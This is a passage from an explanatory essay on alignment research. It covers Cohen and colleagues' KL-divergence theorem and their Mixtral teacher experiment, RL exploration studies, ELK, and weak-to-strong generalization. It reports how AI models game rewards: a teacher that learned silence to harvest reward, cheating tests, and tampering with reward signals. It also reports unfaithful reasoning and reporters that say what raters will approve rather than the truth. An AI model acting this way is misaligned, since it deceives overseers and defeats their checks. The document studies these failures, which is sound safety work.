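Here K of an object is the length of the shortest program that describes it. The first two terms are K of the reward function and K of the new event. The third is K of a single number, the target reward level multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far. The constant d covers the code for searching among plans, applying Bayes' rule and checking a few conditions. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

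The proof takes each program that predicts the person and builds a modified copy. The copy behaves exactly like the original until the new event happens, and from then on does whatever earns a high reward. The extra code takes at most D bits, where D is the number of bits in the formula. The copy therefore starts with at least 1/2ᴰ of the original's weight.

The copy and the original make the same predictions until the event, so no amount of evidence about the person before then can separate them. When the event happens, the copies together still hold at least 1/2ᴰ of the imitator's total weight, and all of them predict reward-seeking. A policy that always seeks reward from then on is therefore at most D bits from the imitator, no matter how long it continues.

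If D were only 20 bits, the copies would hold about a millionth of the weight, and the penalty for switching would be at most 14 nats. Real code for such a switch would be longer. At 1,000 bits, the bound is 693 nats, which is far too much for one short answer but averages less than 0.001 nats per token over an output of a million tokens (the small pieces in which a model writes text). The policy can also imitate people perfectly until something new happens and then use the whole allowance.

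More data about people hardly helps. How long the imitator has watched them affects the theorem's limit only because the simplest events may already have happened. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing in your second month of life. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without bound. The arrival of a particular moment is a new event, and some very distant moments, such as the trillion-trillionth second, have short descriptions.

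Superhuman tasks would regularly produce events that can be described briefly but may never have occurred in the training data, such as a program running more than 50 times as fast as the original. The first use of a new programming language would also be such an event, though it requires no superhuman ability.

The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists within the limit, but a particular training algorithm may not find it. The theorem also doesn't show that the policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues reach that conclusion by assuming that the reward is flawed enough to make getting nearly maximal reward dangerous, for instance because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward signal.

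They also don't conclude that KL divergence is the wrong measure. Any finite limit on KL divergence rules out acts to which the base model gives a probability of exactly zero. A limit on total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability, wouldn't rule them out. The agent would move as much probability as the limit allowed onto the acts with the highest reward, even if the base model were a perfect copy of a trustworthy person.

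### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues presented the theorem at a 2025 conference on uncertainty in AI, along with an experiment using Mixtral, an open language model. One agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the Mixtral base model played the student. After each student reply, a smaller language model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. The episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

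The researchers first tried an ordinary penalty for each token but couldn't find a suitable weight. Once the agent discovered a strategy with enough reward, the penalty no longer mattered, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. Given the odds formula, we would expect the range of useful weights to be narrow. The researchers then replaced the penalty with a system that enforced a fixed limit on total divergence from the base model in each episode, set at 10 nats in some training runs and 20 in others.

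With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and because silent turns took up very little text, many more of them fit into an episode. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it couldn't change the spacing or ensure the student's silence, but it still used most of its budget to move toward empty replies.

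Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Once a transcript contains several empty turns, a text predictor assigns high probability to another, so continuing adds almost no divergence. This resembles the proof, in which the policy incurs a one-time divergence to switch and then follows a simple pattern. When the researchers doubled episode length but kept the same limit on total divergence, the average divergence per token halved. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a limit of 10 nats and rose with a limit of 20. Developers who look only at the average per token could miss such a change.

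GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts without human judges. It chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of comparisons and over the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%, and it chose the 10-nat teacher over the 20-nat teacher in 82.3%. It also rated the base model's teacher more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat teacher in 96% of comparisons.

A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behavior certain when the base model gives it a probability of one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep responding with silence when a student says things like "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the base model overestimates how often real teachers would stay silent, and that training exploited this error.

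The experiment supports only part of the theory, which predicts that more capable agents will behave in ways that are simple because they maximize reward. Silence is simple and probably earns the highest reward, but that isn't why it is simple, as the researchers acknowledge. They also did only seven training runs, one of which they discarded because the agent earned too little reward, and the task was one that people do every day. Mixtral was trained on internet text, which includes broken transcripts and empty messages, and nobody had trained it to imitate good teachers.

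The theorem's larger limitation is that it concerns an ideal predictor, Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run. Mixtral is not a Bayesian reasoner that considers every program. Cohen and colleagues respond that the ideal represents extremely careful and open-minded prediction, so a problem there should worry us more as real predictors improve. That is reasonable, but real networks also have biases that the ideal lacks. If pretraining makes it hard for a network to represent "honest until something new happens", the switch could incur a much larger penalty than its length in code suggests. The persona selection model would predict something like this, since few characters in human text behave that way.

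### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a cautious one. It keeps only the more plausible explanations of the person's behavior and gives each act the lowest probability that any of those explanations gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person what to do.

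Suppose three explanations seem equally plausible. They give tampering with the timer probabilities of 10%, 5% and 0%, and give the remaining probability to honest work. An ordinary imitator averages them and gives tampering 5%, which training can then amplify. The cautious imitator uses the lowest of the three probabilities for each action, so it gives tampering 0% and honest work 90%, and it asks for help the other 10% of the time. A reinforcement learner with a limited KL divergence from this imitator can't tamper.

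This works as long as the imitator keeps the true explanation, which the researchers can make as likely as they want by discarding fewer explanations. The cautious imitator then never gives an act a higher probability than the person would, so staying close to it is at least as strict as staying close to her. An earlier theorem also limits how often it asks questions. The cubes of its probability of asking at each step have a finite sum, even over infinitely many steps. The probability therefore shrinks toward zero, but the questions might never stop. For example, a probability of one over the square root of the number of steps would satisfy the condition.

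Nobody knows a practical way to build this imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might stand in for the set of explanations, but they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the models might all miss the same possibility. They also concede that staying close to human behavior could limit what an AI achieves. They hope for performance that is safe and "decently-superhuman" rather than the best possible.

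When an imitator needs help with a superhuman task, the person it asks may not know what to do either. An engineer can tell the imitator not to change the timer, but can't demonstrate the next step toward a 52x speedup if nobody has found that step. People can answer the imitator's questions about standards of conduct, but it may have to stop if it needs help with the work itself.

Readers of the paper disagreed about how serious this is. One objected that the plan works only until we want an AI to do something we couldn't do ourselves, and that we would then need a more direct definition of good and bad. Another replied that if we can extend past rewards to a new situation, we can probably extend our idea of normal behavior too, though normal behavior isn't always safe. The first reader thought that reward extends further, because we could confidently reward an AI for winning at chess or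 curing malaria even if it took some steps that no person would.

Curing malaria is a favorable example because we could check whether people still got the disease. Even then, a reward for fewer cases wouldn't account for harm the AI did along the way unless somebody had thought to include it. For a result that nobody can check, such as advice about the distant future, we have no reliable reward to extend. An idea of normal behavior, such as not inventing evidence, might be more useful there.

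What counts as normal behavior also depends on how we describe it. A chess move that no one has ever played is abnormal as a move but normal as an attempt to win within the rules. Another reader suggested measuring divergence at several scales, so that an output would have to look normal both token by token and in a short summary. A summary like "the teacher ignored the student for the whole lesson" would stand out even if each empty line looked likely after the one before it. The reader noted that a penalty for diverging from the true human policy should do this automatically, but that developers have only an imitation of that policy. It would take an experiment to find out whether summaries of exploits are less likely than summaries of intended work.

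## Whether reinforcement learning finds behavior the prior did not supply

Training can only reinforce behavior that a model has tried. Even if reward alone determines which of those behaviors are reinforced, the base model helps determine which ones are tried. The third premise, that optimization pressure alone determines which behavior training reinforces, would hold only if training moved the model so far from the base model's habits that they no longer mattered.

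### What a model has to try first

A model's support is the set of outputs it could produce. For a language model, that is strictly speaking every text, but most texts are far too unlikely to turn up in training. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Su and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only the rewarded outputs that a model is likely to produce within a fixed number of attempts. If a solution has a probability of one in a thousand, 64 attempts have about a 6% chance of including it, and 1,024 attempts have about a 64% chance. If its probability is one in a million, even 1,024 attempts have a 0.1% chance.

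*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model that exactly copies a person's recorded actions can miss actions that the person sometimes takes but didn't happen to take in the recordings. Reinforcement learning that relies on the model's own attempts may then be unable to match or surpass the person. The model may also try some actions too rarely. If a person takes an action 10% of the time and the model takes it 0.1% of the time, training needs about 100 times as many attempts for the action to appear as it would at the person's rate.

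One remedy is to make the imitator vary its actions more where it has seen few examples. This made later reinforcement learning more effective on robot control tasks, but the experiments didn't include language models.

But Cohen and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can exploit an imitator's uncertainty about what people would do, so the extra variety that lets training find an honest solution to an unfamiliar task can also let it find an exploit.

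### Going a long way in small steps

Each round of training changes what the model will try in the next round, so after practice on easier problems the model may find a solution that it couldn't find before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains this with a "multiplicative barrier", meaning that the probability of getting a whole solution right falls exponentially with the number of steps.

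Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts, too rarely to learn much from training on it. But it solves two-step problems 9% of the time, which is enough to learn from. If training on those raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will solve the ten-step problem 35% of the time. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already take, but the full solution is now about 59,000 times as likely.

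Reinforcement learning can also make exploits with several steps more likely by rewarding the skills they require. To cheat on a test, a model might have to read the code that runs the test, notice a case the test doesn't cover, and write a program that exploits the gap. Ordinary programming tasks reward a model for reading code carefully and noticing missing cases, so it can learn most of the skills it needs to cheat without being rewarded for cheating.

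### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, shows how far a program can move from human habits. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it through games against itself. In March 2016, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo astonished professional commentators with move 37. Its model of human play put the chance of a human making that move at about 1 in 10,000.

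About 325 points on the board were still empty, so a random choice would have been roughly 30 times as likely to land there as a choice based on the human games. The human games therefore counted against the move. AlphaGo played it anyway because it searched many possible continuations and estimated that the move improved its chances of winning, and it went on to win the game.

In 2017, DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without human games. It started by playing at random and learned only from games against itself. For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it after less than a day of training. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and later chose some previously unknown variations more often.

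Optimization alone can therefore produce superhuman ability in Go. But the objection is worrying because a program might score well without doing what its raters intended, and this can't happen in Go. There are no raters, the rules determine exactly who has won, and winning is all that anyone wanted from the program, so a winning move is good even if it looks strange.

Reward is also easy to come by in Go. Even when both players move at random, one of them wins, so half of all attempts earn a reward from the start. But a language model that wrote random text would almost never earn a reward for proving a theorem. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, conclude that learning from experience alone isn't yet practical for reasoning in language models, so the question is how good the prior has to be.

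### Problems the base model doesn't solve

Researchers often evaluate language models with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If reinforcement learning improves pass@1 but the base model catches up with the trained model when each gets many attempts, training has mostly raised the probability of solutions the base model could already produce.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did far better than their base models on a single attempt, but that this lead often disappeared when both had enough attempts. In *The Invisible Leash* (2025), Wu and colleagues emphasize the theoretical limit that training on a model's own outputs can't amplify a solution the model has zero probability of producing. But Liu and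 colleagues report in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged training allowed a model to solve some problems that its base model failed to solve even after many attempts.

It is hard to tell from ordinary language models whether reinforcement learning finds behavior the prior did not supply, because nobody knows exactly what their pretraining text contained. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by inventing a small artificial language. Its rules replace one symbol with a string, such as b with dff, and can also be applied in reverse. They pretrained a small model on long chains of steps, each applying one rule. They then gave it long strings and rewarded it for reducing each one to the symbol it came from.

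On the harder problems, the usual step-by-step solution didn't fit within the model's 256-token limit, so the model needed shortcuts. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 test problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems on those levels within 16 attempts.

The researchers could check every step against the rules, so they knew how the model had done this. It had learned to combine several valid steps into one. For example, if ae reduces to c and bc reduces to a, the model could go straight from bae to a. The pretraining data contained no such shortcuts. Early in training, the model mostly got better at single steps. Shortcuts began to increase after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single steps by about round 12,500.

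Discovering the shortcuts still depended heavily on the prior. When the pretraining data contained as many reductions overall but fewer long chains of them, the model never reliably learned the shortcuts.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on simplifying logical circuits. They first taught it to remove one circuit element at a time, using made-up names so that it couldn't easily rely on what it already knew about logic. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four increasingly difficult levels within 16 attempts. Before reinforcement learning, it had rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts. In seven of the nine circuits where they tested this, the model also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required.

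These results show that training can produce methods that the starting model practically never used. But both tasks were hard because of the length limit. With a higher limit, the starting model might have solved many of the problems one step at a time. A superhuman task may require a step that the model can't take at all.

### Having the parts without the whole

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested whether a model can learn to combine skills it has practised only separately. One skill was moving the first digit of a five-digit number to the end, and the other was adding three to the first digit and keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying them in that order turns 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Each test problem required two to four operations in sequence, with at least one of each kind.

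Qu gave three small models different amounts of practice, then trained them all with the same reinforcement learning. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded before and after the reinforcement learning.

| Practice before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skill | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both skills, never combined | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
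| Both skills and 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| Both skills and 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

In the second row, all three models performed each skill almost perfectly on its own, but none solved a single test problem in 64 attempts. Two of them learned nothing from reinforcement learning. The third, Gemma, reached a 48% success rate on the test problems because it occasionally succeeded on the training problems. Before reinforcement learning, it solved only 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each.

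A model can earn reward on a superhuman task by solving it honestly or by finding an exploit. It may know every technique that a 52x speedup requires and still not learn the honest solution from training, because it never combines enough of them to earn a reward. Training may, however, build on an exploit that works in only a handful of attempts. Developers can't rule out such an exploit by sampling a few dozen answers to each of a few hundred test problems. Gemma had no successes in 64 attempts at each of 150 test problems.

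Testing skills one at a time can also give misleading results. Some of Qu's models had seen the second skill only in combined examples. They almost always failed when asked to perform it alone, but they used it in some complete solutions. Reinforcement learning raised their success rates to between 17% and 40%.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from studying models at different stages of learning a task. Qu argues that if a model already finds complete solutions fairly often, reinforcement learning mainly makes them more likely, as Yue and colleagues observed. If the model has the parts of a solution but rarely combines them, training can add new behavior, provided some combination earns a reward. If it lacks a necessary part, training has little to reinforce, and developers first have to teach that part in another way.

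What counts as new also depends on the number of samples. A solution with a probability of one in 100,000 would look new to a researcher who took 1,000 samples, but not to one who took a million. Large samples can also make it look as if a model already had an ability it lacked, since a model that guesses often enough will get some answers right by luck.

The findings also depend on how long training runs. If training in the artificial language had stopped after 4,000 rounds, researchers would have seen the model get better at single steps and might have concluded that training never produces new methods.

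Shen and colleagues pretrained models on human chess games, trained them on written-out lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, with a reward only if every move was right. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the models already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% to one of a model's top three choices, but it also sometimes made a model more confident in a wrong move.

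The reward was exact, so no wrong move on those puzzles could have earned it. The models presumably carried over habits that had worked on other puzzles. This is another reason to doubt "alone", because what training reinforces on one problem also depends on what the network treats as similar. Bad habits can spread this way as well as good ones, so this isn't reassuring.

Differences from pretraining also persisted after a lot of reinforcement learning, at least in the range tested. Models that predicted human games better before reinforcement learning solved puzzles better after it, and the rank correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.99 as the amount of reinforcement learning increased. These were differences in chess ability, though, and a tendency to act as people intend might fade sooner.

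Marks and colleagues cite two studies that may also be compatible, one by Donoway and colleagues on chess puzzles and one by Guo and colleagues on ciphers. On Qu's account, the models' success with the puzzles and difficulty with the ciphers would depend on whether they had the necessary parts and ever combined them successfully.

To compare such cases, we would like to know how much of a model's ability came from training and how much was already there. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before training, and proposes measuring how much information the model absorbs. Researchers add up the model's loss, in bits, on each training example when it is first used, then subtract the finished model's total loss on the same examples. If the totals were 3,000 and 1,000 bits, the model would have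 absorbed 2,000 bits. We would expect bringing out a hidden ability to take far fewer bits than teaching a new one.

One study of network internals gives some support to the view that reinforcement learning adds something the prior did not supply. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features whose scores for involvement in reasoning were indistinguishable from zero early in reinforcement learning but clearly positive by the end. The researchers conclude that training built these reasoning behaviors from scratch, but the network may already have represented something similar without using it for reasoning.

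When a base model almost never succeeds at a task, developers can first train it on examples from another AI. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), the base model could solve almost none of a set of logic puzzles, so the researchers first trained it on correct solutions written by a DeepSeek model. This training included no mathematics, but it also raised the share of hard mathematics problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts from 16% to 23%. A model trained this way may start reinforcement learning with habits from another system's training as well as from human text.

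### Which shortcuts survive

In the artificial language, the reward depended only on the answer's format and final symbol, so an answer could contain an invalid step and still earn full reward. Reinforcement learning nevertheless produced mostly valid shortcuts. Training the model to copy its own successful answers, a simpler method, produced many more invalid ones.

Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two methods use failures. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and four succeed. An invalid step appears in one of the four successes and in six of the 12 failures. Copying the successes teaches the model that step. GRPO compares successes with failures and makes the step less likely because it is more common among the failures.

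This protection depends on invalid steps usually leading to the wrong answer. An exploit that reliably passes the check would appear mostly among the successes, so the same comparison would strengthen it. In this experiment, a model with no human text in its prior learned legitimate methods because they worked better than illegitimate ones. A check can therefore replace some of the protection that the prior gives, but only if exploits rarely pass it.

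### How one reward changes what the next can reinforce

Developers usually train a model on several kinds of tasks, and what it learns on one can determine what it tries on the next. Wei and colleagues studied this in two language models, using one reward for correct mathematical answers and another for following explicit instructions, such as limits on length or format.

Mathematics training made one of the models, Qwen3-8B-Base, better at following instructions on a single attempt, raising its average success rate by 6.5 percentage points. But the share of instructions it followed at least once in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points. The model had become more consistent in both its successes and its failures.

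Training on instructions damaged the model's mathematics more. The model began to state an answer immediately instead of working toward it, and it solved fewer problems even with many attempts. When the researchers then switched to mathematics training, 33.6% of the problems had both right and wrong attempts. After 20 steps, only 1.6% did. GRPO can learn only from such problems, and the model still failed every attempt on about half of the problems.

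Training mostly reordered options that the base model already favored. At the token positions where probabilities changed most, 89% to 99% of the trained models' top choices had been among the base model's top three. The first token of an answer was an exception. On competition mathematics, the first token that instruction training made most likely had typically ranked about 15th in one base model and 18th in the other, with average probabilities of 1.9% and 0.4%. Because the opening affected whether the model worked through the problem, making one unlikely token likely could change the whole answer.

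The strongest KL penalty the researchers tried largely preserved mathematical performance during later instruction training, but it allowed the smallest improvement in following instructions. They ran each training setup only once, so the exact figures could change with another run.

If reinforcement learning affects conduct the way it affects problem solving, the order of training could help or hinder intended behavior. Long training on well-checked tasks might make cheating so rare that later training almost never samples it. But training first on a task that rewards cheating might make honest attempts too rare to recover. Gemma's few successes suggest that cheating would have to become very rare for the early training on well-checked tasks to prevent it later.

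### Reasoning text that reward doesn't check

Many models write out their reasoning before answering. When reward depends only on the final answer, the model has no direct incentive to keep this text readable or accurate. We can therefore study the text to see what happens to habits learned from human writing when they don't directly affect reward.

One sign of drift is a change in the model's language. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, which it had trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, mixed languages in its reasoning and was often hard to read. For its next model, R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language and accepted a slight loss in performance. That loss suggests, but doesn't establish, that the drift had been a little useful.

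The text can also remain ordinary English but stop contributing to the answer in the way it seems to. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzles and measured two properties of its reasoning.

The researchers tested whether the model used its reasoning by cutting the text off at each point and checking how likely the model then was to give its final answer. If the answer is 90% likely before any reasoning and 91% likely at the end, the reasoning has contributed almost nothing. They tested whether the reasoning was complete enough to follow by removing the answer and asking another model to work it out from the text, with and without the original question. If the two guesses agreed, the reasoning contained enough information to determine an answer.

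After training, the model relied less on its reasoning on 19 of the 40 tasks, and its reasoning text became less sufficient on 17. On 18 tasks, its final reliance score was below 0.1, which suggests that it had effectively settled on an answer before reasoning. On one task, which involved rearranging a grid of numbers, it got more answers right while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

The prior persisted, however. The model's reasoning tended to be informative after training on the same tasks where it had been informative before. The correlation between the two was 0.62, compared with 0.40 for reliance. On tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, both properties reliably improved, probably because the model couldn't have improved so much without using its reasoning.

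We might therefore expect models to rely heavily on written reasoning in superhuman tasks, which are too hard to answer at once. But people might not be able to follow that reasoning, because a private shorthand could help the model just as much as plain English. Yu and colleagues restored both properties with a small amount of training on good examples, or by adding them to the reward, which didn't reduce accuracy. Habits that people want to keep, possibly including honesty about how the model got its result, may need this kind of support if the main reward doesn't cover them.

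### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitating humans can't take AI much beyond what people already know. They also argue that useful human data is running out in fields such as mathematics and programming. They expect future systems to learn mainly by acting in the world over long periods and observing the results. Such systems might reason in ways that don't resemble human language.

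Silver and Sutton are equally critical of training on human approval. Raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, so they reward what looks good to them. A system trained this way can't discover a better strategy if its raters don't recognize that it is better. Silver and Sutton want rewards based on measured consequences instead, such as exam results for a teaching assistant or heart rate and sleep for a health assistant.

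They accept many of the objection's claims about the limits of human text, but they see a different remedy. If reward comes from real consequences, it matters less that raters can't tell a good answer from a convincing one. This works well in Go, where the program can measure the consequence people care about. In most other fields, what can be measured can differ from what people care about. A health assistant rewarded for a lower resting heart rate could recommend a drug that slows the heart without making the person any healthier.

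Silver and Sutton anticipate this kind of problem and suggest letting users' feedback determine which measurements count as reward, so that a system can correct its aims when people are unhappy with the results. The person who took the drug might feel worse and complain. But if the drug caused harm only after 20 years, the feedback would come too late. Until then, the system could rely only on what it had learned about people's wishes in cases they could judge.

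## Whether intent learned on tasks people can judge carries over to tasks they cannot

The health assistant learned from cases people could judge, and it may have learned either what people want or what they will say they are happy with. Both lead to the same advice as long as people judge correctly, but they lead to different advice about a drug whose harm appears after 20 years.

The objection's fourth premise is that approval and intent diverge on superhuman tasks. This is much more plausible if restricted to work that nobody can judge, because what matters is whether raters can tell good work from bad. Even then, the divergence does harm only if the model follows approval rather than intent.

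### Two rules with the same reward

A model trained to write programs for engineers to review might learn to do what the reviewers intend (the intent hypothesis) or what they will approve (the approval hypothesis). Whenever the reviewers judge a program correctly, both rules lead to the same program and the same reward.

More training of this kind doesn't help. In Bayesian terms, each correctly judged program is equally likely under both hypotheses, so it leaves the odds between them unchanged. If the odds start at 3 to 1 in favor of intent, they are still 3 to 1 after a million programs. The base model's prior and the training algorithm's biases therefore determine which rule the model learns.

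Reviewers' mistakes distinguish the intent hypothesis from the approval hypothesis, and they favor approval. Suppose that under the intent hypothesis a verdict is wrong only through a random slip, one time in 100. Under the approval hypothesis, the model knows the reviewers' blind spots and predicts 99% of their verdicts, including the wrong ones. Each wrong verdict that follows from a blind spot then multiplies the odds in favor of approval by 99, and three multiply them by almost a million. Real training is much less sensitive to such mistakes, as the rarity of broadly malicious behavior after training on insecure code suggests, but they still favor approval.

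Much therefore depends on how developers handle work that people judge badly. If they leave it out of training, the training data favors neither rule, and the outcome depends on how the model generalizes. If they train on human ratings of it anyway, the reward favors the approval rule, and a good prior has to persist despite that reward.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is the best-known statement of this problem. It describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

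Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and some might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The footage would still look fine, but the predictor could hardly have predicted it without representing the tampering in some way, so the information is somewhere inside the network.

To get at it, people could train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They can only train it on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and they hope it will also answer honestly about the complicated ones. Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training:

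- The direct translator reads the predictor's internal picture of the room and translates it into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator looks through those points for the diamond.
- The human simulator ignores most of that picture. It takes the footage and the actions, works out what a person watching them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

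If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a perfect fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. The intent and approval hypotheses apply the same distinction to everything a model does, not only its answers.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* concludes that an AI trained this way would choose between truth and belief for "inscrutable AI reasons" or by coin flip. The choice probably isn't random, because training algorithms have consistent biases. They might produce the same reporter nearly every time, and we don't know which one.

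Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get better training data. In one, a trusted person would operate the building, try to fool other people, and then label the footage truthfully. This would penalize a reporter that simulates a casual observer. But if there are 100 software flaws a person could think of exploiting, a reporter that simulates an observer who checks for all 100 would still answer every training question correctly. It would fail only when the AI exploits something no person knows, such as an obscure fact about transistors. AI assistants could teach people about transistors, but the reporter could then simulate those better-informed people.

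Each improvement extends the range of tasks on which people can reward honesty, which is valuable in itself, but it doesn't distinguish between the two reporters on tasks beyond that range.

### Which reporter training would find

If the data can't separate the reporters, developers could try to make training favor the direct translator for some other reason. Christiano and colleagues describe how each way of doing this might work, then look for a case where it would fail.

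| Training favors reporters that | Why this might favor the direct translator | When it could favor the human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Have a short description | It needs only a dictionary between two sets of concepts, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | The predictor's concepts are so unlike ours that the dictionary becomes longer than the model |
| Compute little | It can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached | Human reasoning stays equally cheap to imitate, while the predictor's picture gets ever larger |
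| Answer from early stages of the prediction | The theft comes before the footage that shows its effects | A thief disables the camera first, so it is clear early on that nobody will notice |
| Give consistent answers across many scenes | An honest reporter gets consistency for free | A simulator plans its answers so that they fit together |

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a similar case. One could reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a simulator ignores most of that state. But a simulator could use the state as a source of random numbers. If the footage would leave a person 90% sure that the diamond is safe, the simulator could answer "yes" with 90% probability.

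These cases show that failure is possible, but Christiano and colleagues don't claim that it is likely. They look for a method that works in the worst case, so they discard an idea as soon as they find one plausible situation where it fails. Predicting what will happen to actual language models requires knowing which situation those models are in.

Which reporter a model learns depends partly on pretraining, which makes both easier to learn. A base model can already predict what people write, so it has most of what a human simulator needs. It also has human concepts such as "diamond", "fake" and "tampering", which should shorten the dictionary for translating what it knows into human terms. The prior over characters is also divided, because human writing is full of conscientious employees but also of courtiers who tell the king what he wants to hear and students who write for the examiner.

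I expect translation to be easy for a question like "Did you change the function that reads the clock?", because the model took the action itself, in a programming language that people invented, and the question uses ordinary words. Translation would be much harder for an AI that controls hundreds of factories through signals nobody can read.

One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Article review discovering latent knowledge Burns Ye et al* objects to arguments that treat training as choosing among finished rules by comparing their rewards. On this view, reward strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded answer. If a model answered honestly and the rater agreed, training strengthens the honest computation, and a few misjudged cases elsewhere need not cause another to replace it. This fits the evidence that training can reinforce only what a model tries. It is less reassuring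 if misjudged cases are common, because the model will then sometimes try the answer the rater approves instead of the honest one and be rewarded for it.

### Weak teachers and strong students

We can't yet watch people train an AI that far surpasses them at everything. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) simulates the situation with a small language model in place of the human. The OpenAI researchers first trained the small model on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples. They trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. To find out how well the large model could do, they also trained another copy of it on correct answers.

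They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the large model, or student, recovered:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student 70% and the copy trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and that copy. A student that gave the same answers as its teacher would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

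The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. The students nearly always did better than their teachers, but how much better varied widely.

| Task | Share recovered with ordinary training | With the best extra method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and largest student, up from about 25% |
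| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Higher, especially for large students |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers raters prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | About 30–40%, but partly by using the correct answers to decide when to stop training |

Developers rely on the last task when they train with human approval, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues conclude that such training will probably work poorly for superhuman models unless researchers improve it. Even if the student had recovered the whole gap, the main question would have remained open, because the "correct" answers were human preferences and the student would have learned what raters approve of.

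The method that worked well on language questions added a reward for the student's confidence in its own answers, even where the teacher disagreed. This amounts to trusting the student's prior over the teacher's supervision, which succeeds if the student's own inclination is right. On some of the 22 datasets, the method made little difference or did harm. In chess, the researchers had each model teach a slightly larger one. Teaching in steps like this gave only small gains on language questions and none on predicting preferences.

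Cases where the teacher was wrong are the most informative about whether students learned to follow intent or to seek approval, because only in those cases does copying the teacher differ from doing the task. Students repeated some of their teachers' mistakes. When the gap between teacher and student was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student fitted the teacher's errors more closely. But larger students repeated fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more than enough capacity to copy them.

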